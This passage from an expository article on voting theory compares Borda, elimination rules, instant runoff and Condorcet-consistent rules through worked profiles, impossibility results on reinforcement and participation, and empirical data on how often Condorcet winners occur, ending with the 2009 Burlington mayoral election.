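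The construction gives a simple example for s = 0.51. Let 51 voters rank y, x, z, another 51 rank z, x, y, and one rank y, z, x. Candidate x loses to both y and z by 52 to 51. With 0.51 points for second place, x gets 52.02 points, y gets 52 and z gets 51.51, so x wins. Plurality elects y. The result is correct but gives little guidance on which rule to use. The example depends on almost every voter ranking x second and on x losing both contests by a single vote. Such profiles are rare enough that the rules near Borda still do better on average.

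### Removing the low scorers

Borda's guarantee can be applied repeatedly to elect a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner still beats every remaining rival after other candidates drop out, so their Borda total stays above average. If a rule removes only candidates whose totals are at or below the average, recalculates the totals for those who remain, and repeats, it will never remove the Condorcet winner, who will be the last candidate left.

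Of the two best-known rules of this kind, Baldwin's removes only the candidates with the lowest total each time, while Nanson's removes everyone at or below the average. Some versions of Nanson's rule keep candidates who are exactly at the average. In the 81-voter election, both rules remove C, and A then beats B by 41 to 40.

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) considers rules that remove candidates in rounds, using only the current Borda totals. These rules always remove the lowest scorers and stop only when all the remaining candidates are tied. They must also treat candidates alike and give the same result if every ballot is duplicated. Goto and Nakada prove that such a rule is Condorcet-consistent if and only if it never removes a candidate with an above-average total. Of the rules that meet this condition, Baldwin's removes the fewest candidates in each round and Nanson's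 removes the most.

The argument above proves one direction. For the other, Goto and Nakada show that any candidate with an above-average total could be the Condorcet winner, as far as the totals reveal. We can see this by comparing Condorcet's election with another one that has 81 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C |
| 21 | B, A, C |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 13 | C, B, A |

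The Borda totals are again 101 for A, 109 for B and 33 for C, but this time B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 41 to 40 and C by 68 to 13. A rule that removed either A or B based on these totals would remove the Condorcet winner in one of the two elections. The general proof works the same way, dividing the candidate's surplus into small wins over every rival and then adjusting the margins among the rivals to keep their totals the same.

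The University of Melbourne has used these rules. Marquette, Michigan, used them until 1933, when it repealed its ordinance because the count was so complicated.

Goto and Nakada also cite a 1973 result by J. H. Smith on the special role of Borda's points in guaranteeing Condorcet consistency among elimination procedures that use scoring rules. Smith also showed that Borda is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last. Under any other scoring rule, a Condorcet winner can have the lowest score in the first round and be eliminated.

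### How runoffs lose a Condorcet winner

Instant runoff uses plurality scores to decide whom to remove. The following profile shows what can happen:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, c, b |
| 35 | b, c, a |
| 13 | c, a, b |
| 12 | c, b, a |

Candidate c beats a by 60 to 40 and b by 65 to 35, and no voter ranks c last. But c has only 25 first places, against 40 for a and 35 for b, so instant runoff removes c first. Thirteen of c's votes pass to a and twelve to b, and a wins by 53 to 47. With three candidates, plurality with runoff also elects a, since a and b advance to the second round.

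Seventy-five voters rank c second, but their second choices never count, because their first choices are still in the race when c is eliminated. So c never faces a in the final. If six of b's supporters had put c first, c would have had 31 first places and b 29. The rule would then have removed b, and c would have beaten a by 60 to 40. Whether c wins therefore depends on whether c has more first places than b, although c would beat either rival in the final.

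A Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first places always wins under both runoff rules. They win if they reach the last two, so they can lose only by being eliminated earlier. With more than a third of the first places, they cannot come last while three or more candidates remain, and transfers can only add to their votes. In a two-round election, two other candidates cannot both finish ahead of them in the first round, because the three shares would add up to more than 100% of the votes. A Condorcet winner with a smaller share has no such guarantee, and some have lost real elections by being eliminated early.

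### How other rules extend the axiom

The simplest way to make a runoff Condorcet-consistent is to check for a Condorcet winner before removing anyone. Black's rule adds the same check to Borda. Most other Condorcet-consistent rules use one calculation for every profile, chosen so that a Condorcet winner always wins. They differ in what they do when there is no Condorcet winner.

| Rule | Whom it elects | Why a Condorcet winner wins alone |
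|---|---|---|
| Black | The Condorcet winner or, if there is none, the candidate with the highest Borda total | By definition |
| Copeland | The candidate with the most head-to-head wins minus losses | They win every contest, and everyone else loses at least one |
| Maximin | The candidate with the best worst result | Their worst result is above n/2, and everyone else's is below it |
| Kemeny | The top candidate in the ranking that agrees with the voters on the most pairs | Moving them to the top of any ranking increases the agreement |
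| Dodgson | The candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner | They need none |
| Young | The candidate for whom we must delete the fewest ballots so that they lose no contest | They need no deletions, and everyone else needs at least one |
| Ranked pairs | The top candidate in a ranking that gives priority to the largest wins | No win against them exists that could block one of theirs |
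| Schulze | The candidate whose chains of wins to each rival are at least as strong as the rival's chains back | No chain of wins leads to them |

An election with 11 voters can illustrate how the rules work when the axiom doesn't apply. Five voters rank a > b > c, four rank b > c > a, and two rank c > a > b. Candidate a beats b by 7 to 4, b beats c by 9 to 2, and c beats a by 6 to 5, so the results form a cycle.

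| Rule and what it counts | a | b | c | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland: wins minus losses | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, b and c tie |
| Black: Borda total | 12 | 13 | 8 | b |
| Maximin: votes in the worst contest | 5 | 4 | 2 | a |
| Kemeny: agreement with the best ranking headed by the candidate | 21 | 19 | 15 | a |
| Dodgson: swaps needed | 1 | 2 | 4 | a |
| Young: ballots to delete | 1 | 3 | 7 | a |

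Under Kemeny's rule, the ranking a, b, c scores 21, because seven voters prefer a to b, nine prefer b to c and five prefer a to c. Under Dodgson's rule, a needs only one more vote to beat c, which one of the last two voters can supply by swapping c and a. Candidate b needs two more votes to beat a, and c needs four more to beat b.

Ranked pairs first accepts the largest win, b over c by a margin of 7, and then the next largest, a over b by 3. The last win, c over a by 1, would complete a cycle with those two, so the rule discards it. The accepted wins rank a first, b second and c third, so a wins.

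The Schulze rule compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. Candidate a lost directly to c, but the chain from a through b to c has margins of 3 and 7, so its strength is 3. The only chain from c to a is the direct win, with strength 1. Candidate a's win over b has strength 3, while the chain from b through c to a has strength 1. So a wins under this rule as well.

So many of these rules elect candidate a because, as Brandt and colleagues report, maximin, Kemeny, Dodgson, Young, ranked pairs and Schulze always give the same result with three candidates. Condorcet's own proposal also gives this result. He said that when three majority views contradict one another, we should keep the two with the largest majorities. Each candidate in a three-candidate cycle loses one contest, so discarding the smallest win leaves its loser undefeated. That candidate is the maximin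 winner because their worst loss is the smallest.

The rules can disagree when there are four or more candidates, and Condorcet's proposal for that case was too vague to settle the matter. In the 15-voter profile of the previous section, maximin elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, which ranked pairs and Schulze never do. Such disagreements seem uncommon. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, describes his rule as a slight modification of maximin and cites simulations in which the two agree in almost 99% of cases.

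The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Finding the Dodgson winner is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as elections grow. For the Schulze rule, the number of steps grows only with the cube of the number of candidates. The Schulze rule is also by far the most widely used of these rules. The software project Debian adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and by October 2026, by Schulze's count, more than 200 organizations with over four million members were using it. Silla, a Spanish city of about 20,000 people, adopted it for referendums.

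Black's rule can reject a candidate who loses no pairwise contest. Brandt and colleagues give an example with eight voters: three rank a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a, and four rank c, a, b. Candidate c beats a by 5 to 3 but ties with b at 4 to 4, so c isn't a Condorcet winner. Black's rule therefore uses Borda scores and elects a, with 10 points to c's 9. Maximin elects c. If the voter who ranks b, c, a moved c to the top, c would be the Condorcet winner and Black's rule would elect c too.

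Even the rules that remove low Borda scorers can disagree. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. a beats b by 4 to 1, b beats c, and c beats a, the last two each by 3 to 2. The Borda totals are 6 for a, 5 for c and 4 for b, and the average is 5. Baldwin's rule removes only b and then elects c, which beats a. Nanson's rule also removes c, because its total is exactly average, and elects a. Maximin and the five rules equivalent to it declare a tie between a and c, and Copeland's rule declares a tie between all three.

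## What Condorcet consistency gives up

Scoring rules can't guarantee that a Condorcet winner is elected, but they have two properties that every Condorcet-consistent rule lacks once there are enough candidates and voters. The first is that if two groups of voters would choose the same winner separately, they also choose that winner together. The second is that no voter gets a worse result by voting.

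### Two districts with the same winner

A voting rule satisfies reinforcement if, whenever two separate electorates have at least one winner in common, the winners of the combined election are exactly the candidates who won in both. Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because they add up points. A candidate with the highest total in each electorate also has the highest total overall, and anyone who fell short in either electorate falls short of that total.

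H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies reinforcement. Brandt and colleagues give a short proof with nine voters, which Keyvan Kardel found. We can think of the voters as living in two districts:

| District | Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | a, b, c |
| North | 2 | b, c, a |
| North | 2 | c, a, b |
| South | 2 | a, c, b |
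| South | 1 | c, a, b |

The north has a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 2. The rule must elect someone there, so suppose a is a winner. (If a is not, the same argument works after renaming the candidates in the south.) In the south, a beats c by 2 to 1 and b by 3 to 0, so a Condorcet-consistent rule elects a alone. Reinforcement then requires a to win the combined election. But c beats both a and b there by 5 to 4, so Condorcet consistency requires c to win alone. Candidate c lost to b in the north and to a in the south, but beat each of them by a larger margin in the other district.

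Young and Levenglick's argument needed 13 voters. Hervé Moulin asked in a 2022 lecture how few voters are enough, and in the 2025 version of their paper Brandt and colleagues report that with three candidates, the conflict between Condorcet consistency and reinforcement starts at exactly eight. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. For up to seven voters, they found a rule that satisfies both properties, but it's artificial. It picks among the maximin winners using a points system that favours some candidates over others.

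If the rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, five voters are enough for Condorcet consistency to conflict with reinforcement. If two voters have the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c, then c can't be a winner. Otherwise, reinforcement would require c to win after we added a voter with the ranking c, a, b, who alone would elect c, but a beats both rivals by 2 to 1 among those three voters. Equal treatment therefore requires a and b to tie with only the first two voters. It also requires a three-way tie in a three-voter cycle. If we combine the two voters with the cycle, reinforcement requires a tie between a and b. But this is the five-voter election from the previous section in which a beats each rival by 3 to 2, so Condorcet consistency requires a to win alone.

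In 1975 Young showed that scoring rules are the only ones that satisfy reinforcement, treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike, and let a large enough group override a small one. Anyone who insists on reinforcement therefore has little choice but to use a scoring rule.

However, a Condorcet-consistent rule can violate reinforcement only when at least one district has no Condorcet winner. If two districts have the same Condorcet winner, that candidate beats every rival in both and hence overall. Darlington (2017), in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*, describes a four-candidate case where maximin elects A in each of two districts because B, C and D form a cycle with large margins in both. The cycles run in opposite directions, so they cancel when the districts merge, and someone else wins. He concludes that officials should count votes over the whole area the winner will serve,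 which they normally do anyway. That is a fair answer for most elections, but it doesn't explain why a should lose because of three southern voters who collectively prefer a to everyone else.

### Gaining by staying at home

The property about turning up is called participation. It requires that when one more voter joins an election, the new winner is never someone that voter ranks below the old winner. For now we assume that the rule has a way of breaking ties, so there is always a single winner. A violation is known as the no-show paradox. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams first observed it in instant runoff, and an election from the previous section shows how it happens:

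| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, c, b |
| 35 | b, c, a |
| 13 | c, a, b |
| 12 | c, b, a |

Instant runoff removes c and elects a. If eleven of the 35 voters in the second row stay home, b has 24 first-place votes and c has 25, so the rule removes b instead, and c beats a by 49 to 40. Those eleven voters rank c second and a last, so they get a better result by not voting.

Under a scoring rule, a new voter can't help a candidate overtake someone the voter prefers, because a ballot never gives a candidate more points than someone ranked higher on it.

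Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule violates participation. His proof used 25 voters, and Kardel later reduced this to 21. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced it to 12 and showed that 12 is the minimum for four candidates.

The proof uses two changes that can't alter the winner if participation holds. One is adding a voter who ranks the winner first, since any other result would be worse for that voter than abstaining. The other is removing a voter who ranks the winner last. If someone else won without that voter, then voting would make their least favourite candidate win. By combining such changes, we can reach an election where the original winner must still win, even though a different candidate is the Condorcet winner.

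A version of their argument starts with ten voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | b, d, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |

Swapping a with d and b with c on every ballot gives the same profile, so we can assume that a or b wins. The argument for c or d is the mirror image. If two voters with the ranking a, b, c, d join, bringing the total to twelve, the winner must still be a or b.

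If a wins among the twelve voters, a must still win after two voters who rank b, d, c, a leave and one who ranks a, c, d, b joins. But c then beats every rival by 6 to 5.

Suppose b wins instead. Removing one voter who ranks d, c, a, b leaves b the winner. If two voters who rank c, a, b, d are then removed, the winner must be b or d, because those voters rank only d below b. If b wins, adding two voters who rank b, a, d, c must leave b the winner, but a is then the Condorcet winner, by 6 to 5 against b and c and 7 to 4 against d. If d wins, removing one voter who ranks a, b, c, d and adding three who rank d, c, b, a must leave d the winner, but b is then the Condorcet winner, by 6 to 5 against a and c and 7 to 4 against d.

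Every case ends in a contradiction, and none uses more than twelve voters at a time. The proof still works with more candidates, because we can put the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot.

For four candidates and up to eleven voters, the solver produced a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation. The rule is only a look-up table that lists an outcome for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of head-to-head margins. It picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of these cases and always elects a member of the Smith set. A committee of eleven could in principle use it, but might reasonably prefer a rule its members can explain.

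Allowing ties raises the number of voters at which the conflict starts, to 17 if voters judge a tied result by its best candidate and to 14 if they judge it by its worst.

### Why three candidates are different

Moulin also showed that with three candidates, maximin satisfies participation as long as it breaks ties by a fixed order of the candidates. Suppose x wins and a new voter ranks x above y. If y is last on the new ballot, y gains no votes. If y is second, x must be first, so x gains a vote in both contests and x's worst result improves by one, while y's improves by at most one. Either way, y can't overtake x.

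This fails with four candidates because y can be third. In the ten-voter profile above, b and c tie under maximin with a worst result of 3 votes each, b against a and c against d. If the tie-break favours b, a new voter with the ranking a, b, c, d gives c an extra vote against d but gives b none against a, so c wins with 4 although the voter prefers b. If the tie-break favours c, a new voter with the ranking d, c, b, a makes b win in the same way, although this voter prefers c. Maximin therefore violates participation however it breaks the tie.

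Brandt and colleagues prove that, with three candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation must choose among the maximin winners, which leaves hardly any alternative to maximin. Their proof covers rules that may return ties. It assumes that voters judge a tie by the tied candidate they like most, and that duplicating every ballot doesn't change the result.

The 11-voter cycle from the previous section shows why. Five voters rank a, b, c, four rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. Maximin elects a, but Black's rule elects b. If two more voters join and rank b, a, c, then a beats both rivals by 7 to 6, and every Condorcet-consistent rule must elect a. Under Black's rule, or any other Condorcet-consistent rule that elected b among the eleven, b then loses because two voters who rank it first took part. A Condorcet-consistent rule that elected c among the eleven would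 have the same problem, because if six voters who rank c, b, a joined instead, b would beat both rivals and c would lose.

As with reinforcement, the paradox requires an election without a Condorcet winner. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner before a voter arrives and y is afterwards. Then y must have gained a vote against x, so the new voter prefers y to x. Darlington adds that a voter who wants to exploit the paradox also has to know how others will vote, and he regards the combination as too rare to matter. This seems right for deliberate abstention, but the two supporters of b in the example didn't plan anything and were still worse off for voting.

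### Manipulation that a group can recognize

With three or more candidates, every rule except a dictatorship gives some voter an occasion to gain by misreporting their ranking, provided each candidate can win in some election. Usually the voter needs detailed knowledge of the other ballots to notice. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, a paper from November 2026, ask when a group can recognize its opportunity without such knowledge. The group's members know one another's rankings, and they know which candidates could still win after each set of ballots they might cast together. A joint misreport is an obvious group manipulation if at least one of these conditions holds:

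- Honest voting could lead to a result that every member ranks below everything the misreport could lead to.
- The misreport could lead to a result that every member ranks above everything honest voting could lead to.

If voters may have any strict ranking and there are at least three voters and three candidates, every majority-consistent rule that always returns a single winner allows an obvious group manipulation, except when there are exactly four voters and three candidates. Since Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency, this theorem also covers every Condorcet-consistent rule that always returns a single winner.

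The proof again uses a cycle. The voters form three blocks, each with fewer than half of them, that rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, with any others below. If a wins under honest voting, the last two blocks both prefer c to a. Together they are a majority, so they can make c win by all putting c first, whatever the remaining voters do. The same reasoning applies if b or c wins. If any other candidate wins, all the voters prefer a and can elect a by putting a first.

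Four voters can't form three blocks like this, because one block would contain half of them. With four candidates, a cycle of four rankings can be used instead. With three candidates, Arribillaga and colleagues show that the Borda rule is immune. It is also Condorcet-consistent in this case, because a Condorcet winner among four voters wins both contests by at least 3 to 1 and so gets at least 6 Borda points. A rival gets at most 5, with 1 from the contest against the Condorcet winner and 4 from the contest against the third candidate.

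No group with fewer than half the voters has an obvious manipulation. Outside the exceptional case, some bare majority always has one, so with 101 voters the smallest group with an obvious manipulation has 51 members.

The theorem applies equally to instant runoff and plurality, so this drawback isn't specific to Condorcet consistency. It also isn't a reason to prefer Borda in larger elections, because the proof works for Borda there too. With six voters in three blocks of two, any four can elect c by ranking c first and splitting their second places evenly between a and b. Candidate c then has at least 8 points, and the others have at most 6 each.

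### Should cycles cancel?

The nine-voter election is also an example of Saari's main objection to Condorcet. The following table compares the southern voters alone with the whole electorate:

| | Borda points, south | Borda points, both districts |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5 | 11 |
| **c** | 4 | 10 |
| **b** | 0 | 6 |
| **Condorcet winner** | a | c |

The six northern voters give each candidate six points, so Borda elects *a* with or without them. But adding them changes the Condorcet winner from *a* to *c*. Saari thinks this change is a mistake, because he regards a cycle as a tie, and adding a tie shouldn't change the winner.

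He starts with a two-candidate election in which Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40. Pairing off 40 supporters of each leaves five for Sally, who decide the result. For more candidates, he proposes that removing either of two kinds of group should leave the result unchanged: two voters with exactly opposite rankings, or a block of voters who form a complete cycle. Borda and Kemeny both meet the first requirement. Adding the second leads to Borda.

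The political philosopher Mathias Risse disputes that last step in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005). He points out that a cycle treats the candidates equally but doesn't balance the voters' opinions about pairs. Removing the six northern voters takes away four votes for c over a and only two for a over c. This loses nothing if we want to know where each candidate stands in the rankings, but it loses relevant information if we want to know which head-to-head judgements have the most support. So the claim that a cycle is a tie already assumes a view of what the election is for, and Saari can't treat it as neutral. Risse thinks that both approaches are reasonable and that neither side has an argument that should convert the other.

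Saari also argues that head-to-head counts ignore that voters are rational. A three-voter cycle gives the same head-to-head results as one voter who ranks a, b, c, one who ranks c, b, a, and one who irrationally prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. In the second group, the first two voters cancel out, leaving only the irrational one. Risse answers that if the ballots are rankings, we know there are no such voters, and that Borda couldn't handle them anyway. He is wrong on the second point. Saari (2006) notes in *Which is better* that we can compute Borda totals from head-to-head counts, and that the irrational voter then gives every candidate one point. But this doesn't answer Risse's main objection, which was about what makes a group of voters neutral.

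Brandt and colleagues describe another defence of Condorcet consistency. If anyone other than the Condorcet winner is elected, a majority of voters all prefer the same other candidate and could overturn the result by coordinating. In the nine-voter election, five voters prefer c to a. Under Borda, they can all rank c first, b second and a last, so that c wins with 12 points, against 8 for a and 7 for b. Nobody could organize such a majority against c. This is a good reason to elect a Condorcet winner in a committee, where members can reopen a decision. It carries less weight in a large public election, where five ninths of the voters can't easily agree to vote insincerely. In a cycle, the argument doesn't favour any candidate, because whoever wins, some majority can overturn the result. The obvious-manipulation proof relies on this.

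Darlington argues more simply that if majority rule is the only acceptable method for two candidates, Condorcet consistency follows almost automatically, because a Condorcet winner wins every two-candidate race. He defends the premise mainly against range voting, in which voters grade candidates on a scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 99, and 98 voters rate A one point above B while one voter gives A 0 and B 99, B wins by one point.

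But Borda's defenders can accept all of this, since the Borda rule is majority rule when there are only two candidates. They reject the step from two candidates to three. Darlington himself weakens that step with the example of a sports league in which A beats B in all 9 games, B beats C in all 9, and C beats A by 5 to 4. He says A should be champion, with 13 wins, even though C would be champion if B were disqualified, because B's games are evidence about A and C. Counting games won is the Borda rule. A Borda supporter can make the same argument about the nine-voter election, where the results against b favour a.

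The missing principle is what Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a winner still wins if some losing candidates drop out. Borda violates it here, because without b, c beats a by 5 to 4. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no rule based on rankings can satisfy independence for all possible profiles while also treating voters and candidates alike, respecting unanimous preferences and almost always producing a single winner. Dasgupta and Maskin show that electing the Condorcet winner satisfies these conditions for the widest range of possible preferences. It satisfies them whenever the rankings that voters might hold can't form a cycle, and if any other rule satisfies them for some restricted set of rankings, this one does too.

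They also show that if we add a requirement that no group can gain by misreporting, electing the Condorcet winner is the only rule that satisfies all the conditions. If we drop independence, Borda also satisfies the remaining conditions when there are three candidates, provided that no candidate is always first or always last in the rankings voters might hold. So their case for Condorcet over Borda depends on independence, which they concede is the most controversial of their conditions.

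Maskin, one of the two, has since argued for the other side. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), he argues that independence is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. He weakens it just enough to allow this, and proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the weaker version together with several widely accepted conditions. His proof assumed a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan extended it to finite electorates in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (2025). *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a recent swing towards Borda.

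The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, defended Borda as a rough measure of strength of preference, based on how many candidates a voter ranks between two others. This measure decides the nine-voter election. Five voters prefer c to a, and all of them rank the two next to each other. Four prefer a to c, but two of these put b in between, so their preference counts double and a wins by 6 to 5. Whether a should win depends on whether those two voters care more about the choice between a and c, or just happen to think b is better than c.

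## How often the guarantees apply in practice

How much Condorcet consistency settles, and how often it can conflict with reinforcement and participation, depend on how common Condorcet winners are. Theorists first estimated this frequency by calculation, and the results depend heavily on their assumptions about voters.

### When every ranking is equally likely

In the simplest model, each voter independently picks a ranking at random, and all rankings are equally likely. Voting theorists call this impartial culture. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give formulas for very large electorates, which produce these figures:

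| Candidates | Probability of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 74.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% |

With three candidates, a is the Condorcet winner if a beats both b and c. Each contest is equally likely to go either way, so if the two were independent, a would win both with probability 1/4. But four of the six equally likely rankings put a first or last, which means the voter supports a in both contests or in neither, and only two put a in the middle. The correlation between a voter's two votes is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. In a large electorate, a's two margins approximately follow a joint normal distribution with this correlation, and the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4%. Each candidate has the same chance and there can be only one Condorcet winner, so the probability that one exists is three times this, or about 91.2%.

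As the number of candidates grows, a Condorcet winner has to win more contests, and the probability that one exists falls towards zero. The number of voters matters less. With three voters and three candidates, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is 94.4%. An even number of voters also allows ties, but the chance that two given candidates tie is about 8% with 100 voters and 0.25% with 100,000.

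Majority winners are far rarer in this model. With three candidates, each gets about a third of the first-place votes. McCune and Wilson (2026) point out in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* that the chance of anyone getting more than half approaches zero as the electorate grows. Condorcet consistency would therefore apply to nine in ten large three-candidate elections, and majority consistency to almost none.

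The model overstates cycles because it makes all candidates equally popular on average, so every contest is nearly tied and chance decides it. If each of 100,000 voters had a 51% chance of preferring a to b, a would almost certainly win that contest. Real voters also tend to agree about which candidates resemble one another, so some rankings are much more common than others. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations that place 15 voters and the candidates in a space of political positions. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three candidates and in 59% with fifty.

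Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, shows that some distributions of rankings make a Condorcet winner much less likely than equally likely rankings do. Suppose each voter chooses at random among only three rankings: a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. In a large electorate, about two thirds will prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a, so a cycle is almost certain. Whether cycles are rare in practice therefore depends on how real voters rank the candidates, which mathematics alone can't determine.

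### Voters on a line

Cycles cannot occur when voters' preferences are single-peaked. This means that all voters agree on how the candidates line up from left to right, and each voter prefers the nearer of any two candidates on the same side of their favourite. With three candidates in the order a, b, c, nobody ranks b last, which excludes the rankings a, c, b and c, a, b.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd. This is the median voter theorem. The winner is m, the favourite of the middle voter when voters are ordered by the position of their favourites. Against any rival to the right of m, the middle voter and everyone to their left prefer m, because m is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the rival. Those voters are a majority. The same argument works for rivals to the left, so m beats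 every rival.

With an even number of voters, the two middle voters may have different favourites, and those two candidates can tie. If the middle voters share a favourite, the proof still works. For example, in the 100-voter election where instant runoff eliminated the Condorcet winner c, the rankings are single-peaked in the order a, c, b. On one side 40 voters favour a, and on the other 35 favour b, so both middle voters favour c.

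The proof fails if voters care about two issues and their positions on one don't match their positions on the other, because the voters no longer fall in a single order with a middle. For example, suppose three voters are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 10, and a candidate is 2 units clockwise from each voter along the sides. Every voter is then 2 units from one candidate, 8 from another and about 9.2 from the third. If voters prefer nearer candidates, their rankings are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, which is the standard cycle.

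Charles Plott showed in 1967 that if every point in such a space is a possible option, a Condorcet winner generally requires voters to be balanced in opposite directions around it. A large electorate is very unlikely to have this symmetry. But an election offers only a few candidates, and a cycle among them is much less likely. McCune and Wilson simulated elections with 4,001 voters and three candidates, in one and two dimensions and with varying degrees of polarization. More than 99% of these elections had a Condorcet winner.

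### What real ballots show

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four large collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The American collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, and the rest are for public office. The two exceptions, a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis and a 2022 school board election in Oakland, each had a cycle in which one head-to-head contest was decided by fewer than 50 votes.

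The online polls are very different. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots, so ties are probably a large part of why the others had no Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) supports this. In its collection of sports results, city rankings and other data, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had a candidate who lost no contest but tied at least one.

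Majority winners are less common than Condorcet winners, and their frequency varies much more. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 elections without a majority winner and estimates that at least 100 others had one. In Scotland, where council elections usually fill several seats and attract more candidates, Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* lists only 13 elections with a majority winner.

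Of the 182 American elections, 181 had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate in all but two, Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022. Including elections with a majority winner, whom instant runoff always elects, would lower the failure rate further. The rate is higher in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023), which covers 1,171 elections, most of them for several seats. Thirteen had no Condorcet winner. In another 52, or 4.5% of the remainder, single-seat instant runoff would have failed to elect the Condorcet winner no matter how many rankings it counted on each ballot. Parties often nominate several candidates in multi-seat elections, so these results are a poor guide to ordinary single-seat races, but they may better show what happens when a party doesn't settle on one nominee.

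The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* concludes that choosing between instant runoff and a Condorcet-consistent rule makes little practical difference. It covers about 4,000 elections and is probably the largest study of its kind. Its conclusion is a fair summary of the averages, but the choice did matter in Burlington, where voters repealed instant runoff after their election.

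Plurality elects the Condorcet winner less often. *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far*, published by FairVote, a group that advocates instant runoff, counts seven elections in which plurality would have missed the Condorcet winner. For national elections, we have to rely on opinion surveys. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated the parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared the Condorcet winner with the actual result. The Condorcet winner was the largest party in 68% of parliamentary elections held under plurality and received the most votes in 79% of presidential elections.

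Barbaro and Kurella found no cycle at the top in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. Among the 41 presidential elections they found one, in Peru in 2011, and it disappeared when they weighted the respondents to match the electorate. The median voter theorem can't explain why cycles were so rare, because describing the ratings took two or three dimensions in 83% of the elections. Their explanation is that preferences only need to be roughly single-peaked. The candidate in the middle can be some people's last choice, as long as this is less common than for the candidates on either side.

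In a survey on the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. D66 also beat the Greens, so reversing the first two results would produce a cycle. Both margins are small, but only one strict ranking helps with both reversals (Greens, VVD, D66), and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it. New respondents with other rankings would mostly help one reversal while hindering the other, or help neither.

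Barbaro and Kurella themselves cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, which found that each had at least one party that lost to no other, but most had no party that beat every other outright. Condorcet consistency would not apply to elections without such an outright winner. The surveys of parliamentary elections also treat each party as a single option, so they can't show whether candidates of the same party would form a cycle.

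### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff in March 2009. The table shows the ballots after the removal of the two weakest candidates.

| First choice | Then Kiss | Then Montroll | Then Wright | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kiss** | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| **Montroll** | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| **Wright** | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

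Bob Kiss was the Progressive incumbent, Andy Montroll a Democrat and Kurt Wright a Republican. Montroll had the fewest first-place votes, so the rule eliminated him. Of his ballots, 1,332 went to Kiss and 767 to Wright, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 votes to 4,064.

Montroll would have beaten either Kiss or Wright head-to-head. Against Kiss, his own 2,554 votes plus 1,513 from Wright's supporters would have given him a 4,067 to 3,477 win. Against Wright, his own votes plus 2,043 from Kiss's supporters would have given him a 4,597 to 3,668 win. Plurality would have elected Wright, who loses head-to-head to both Montroll and Kiss, so the three standards produce three different mayors.

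### Alaska, August 2022

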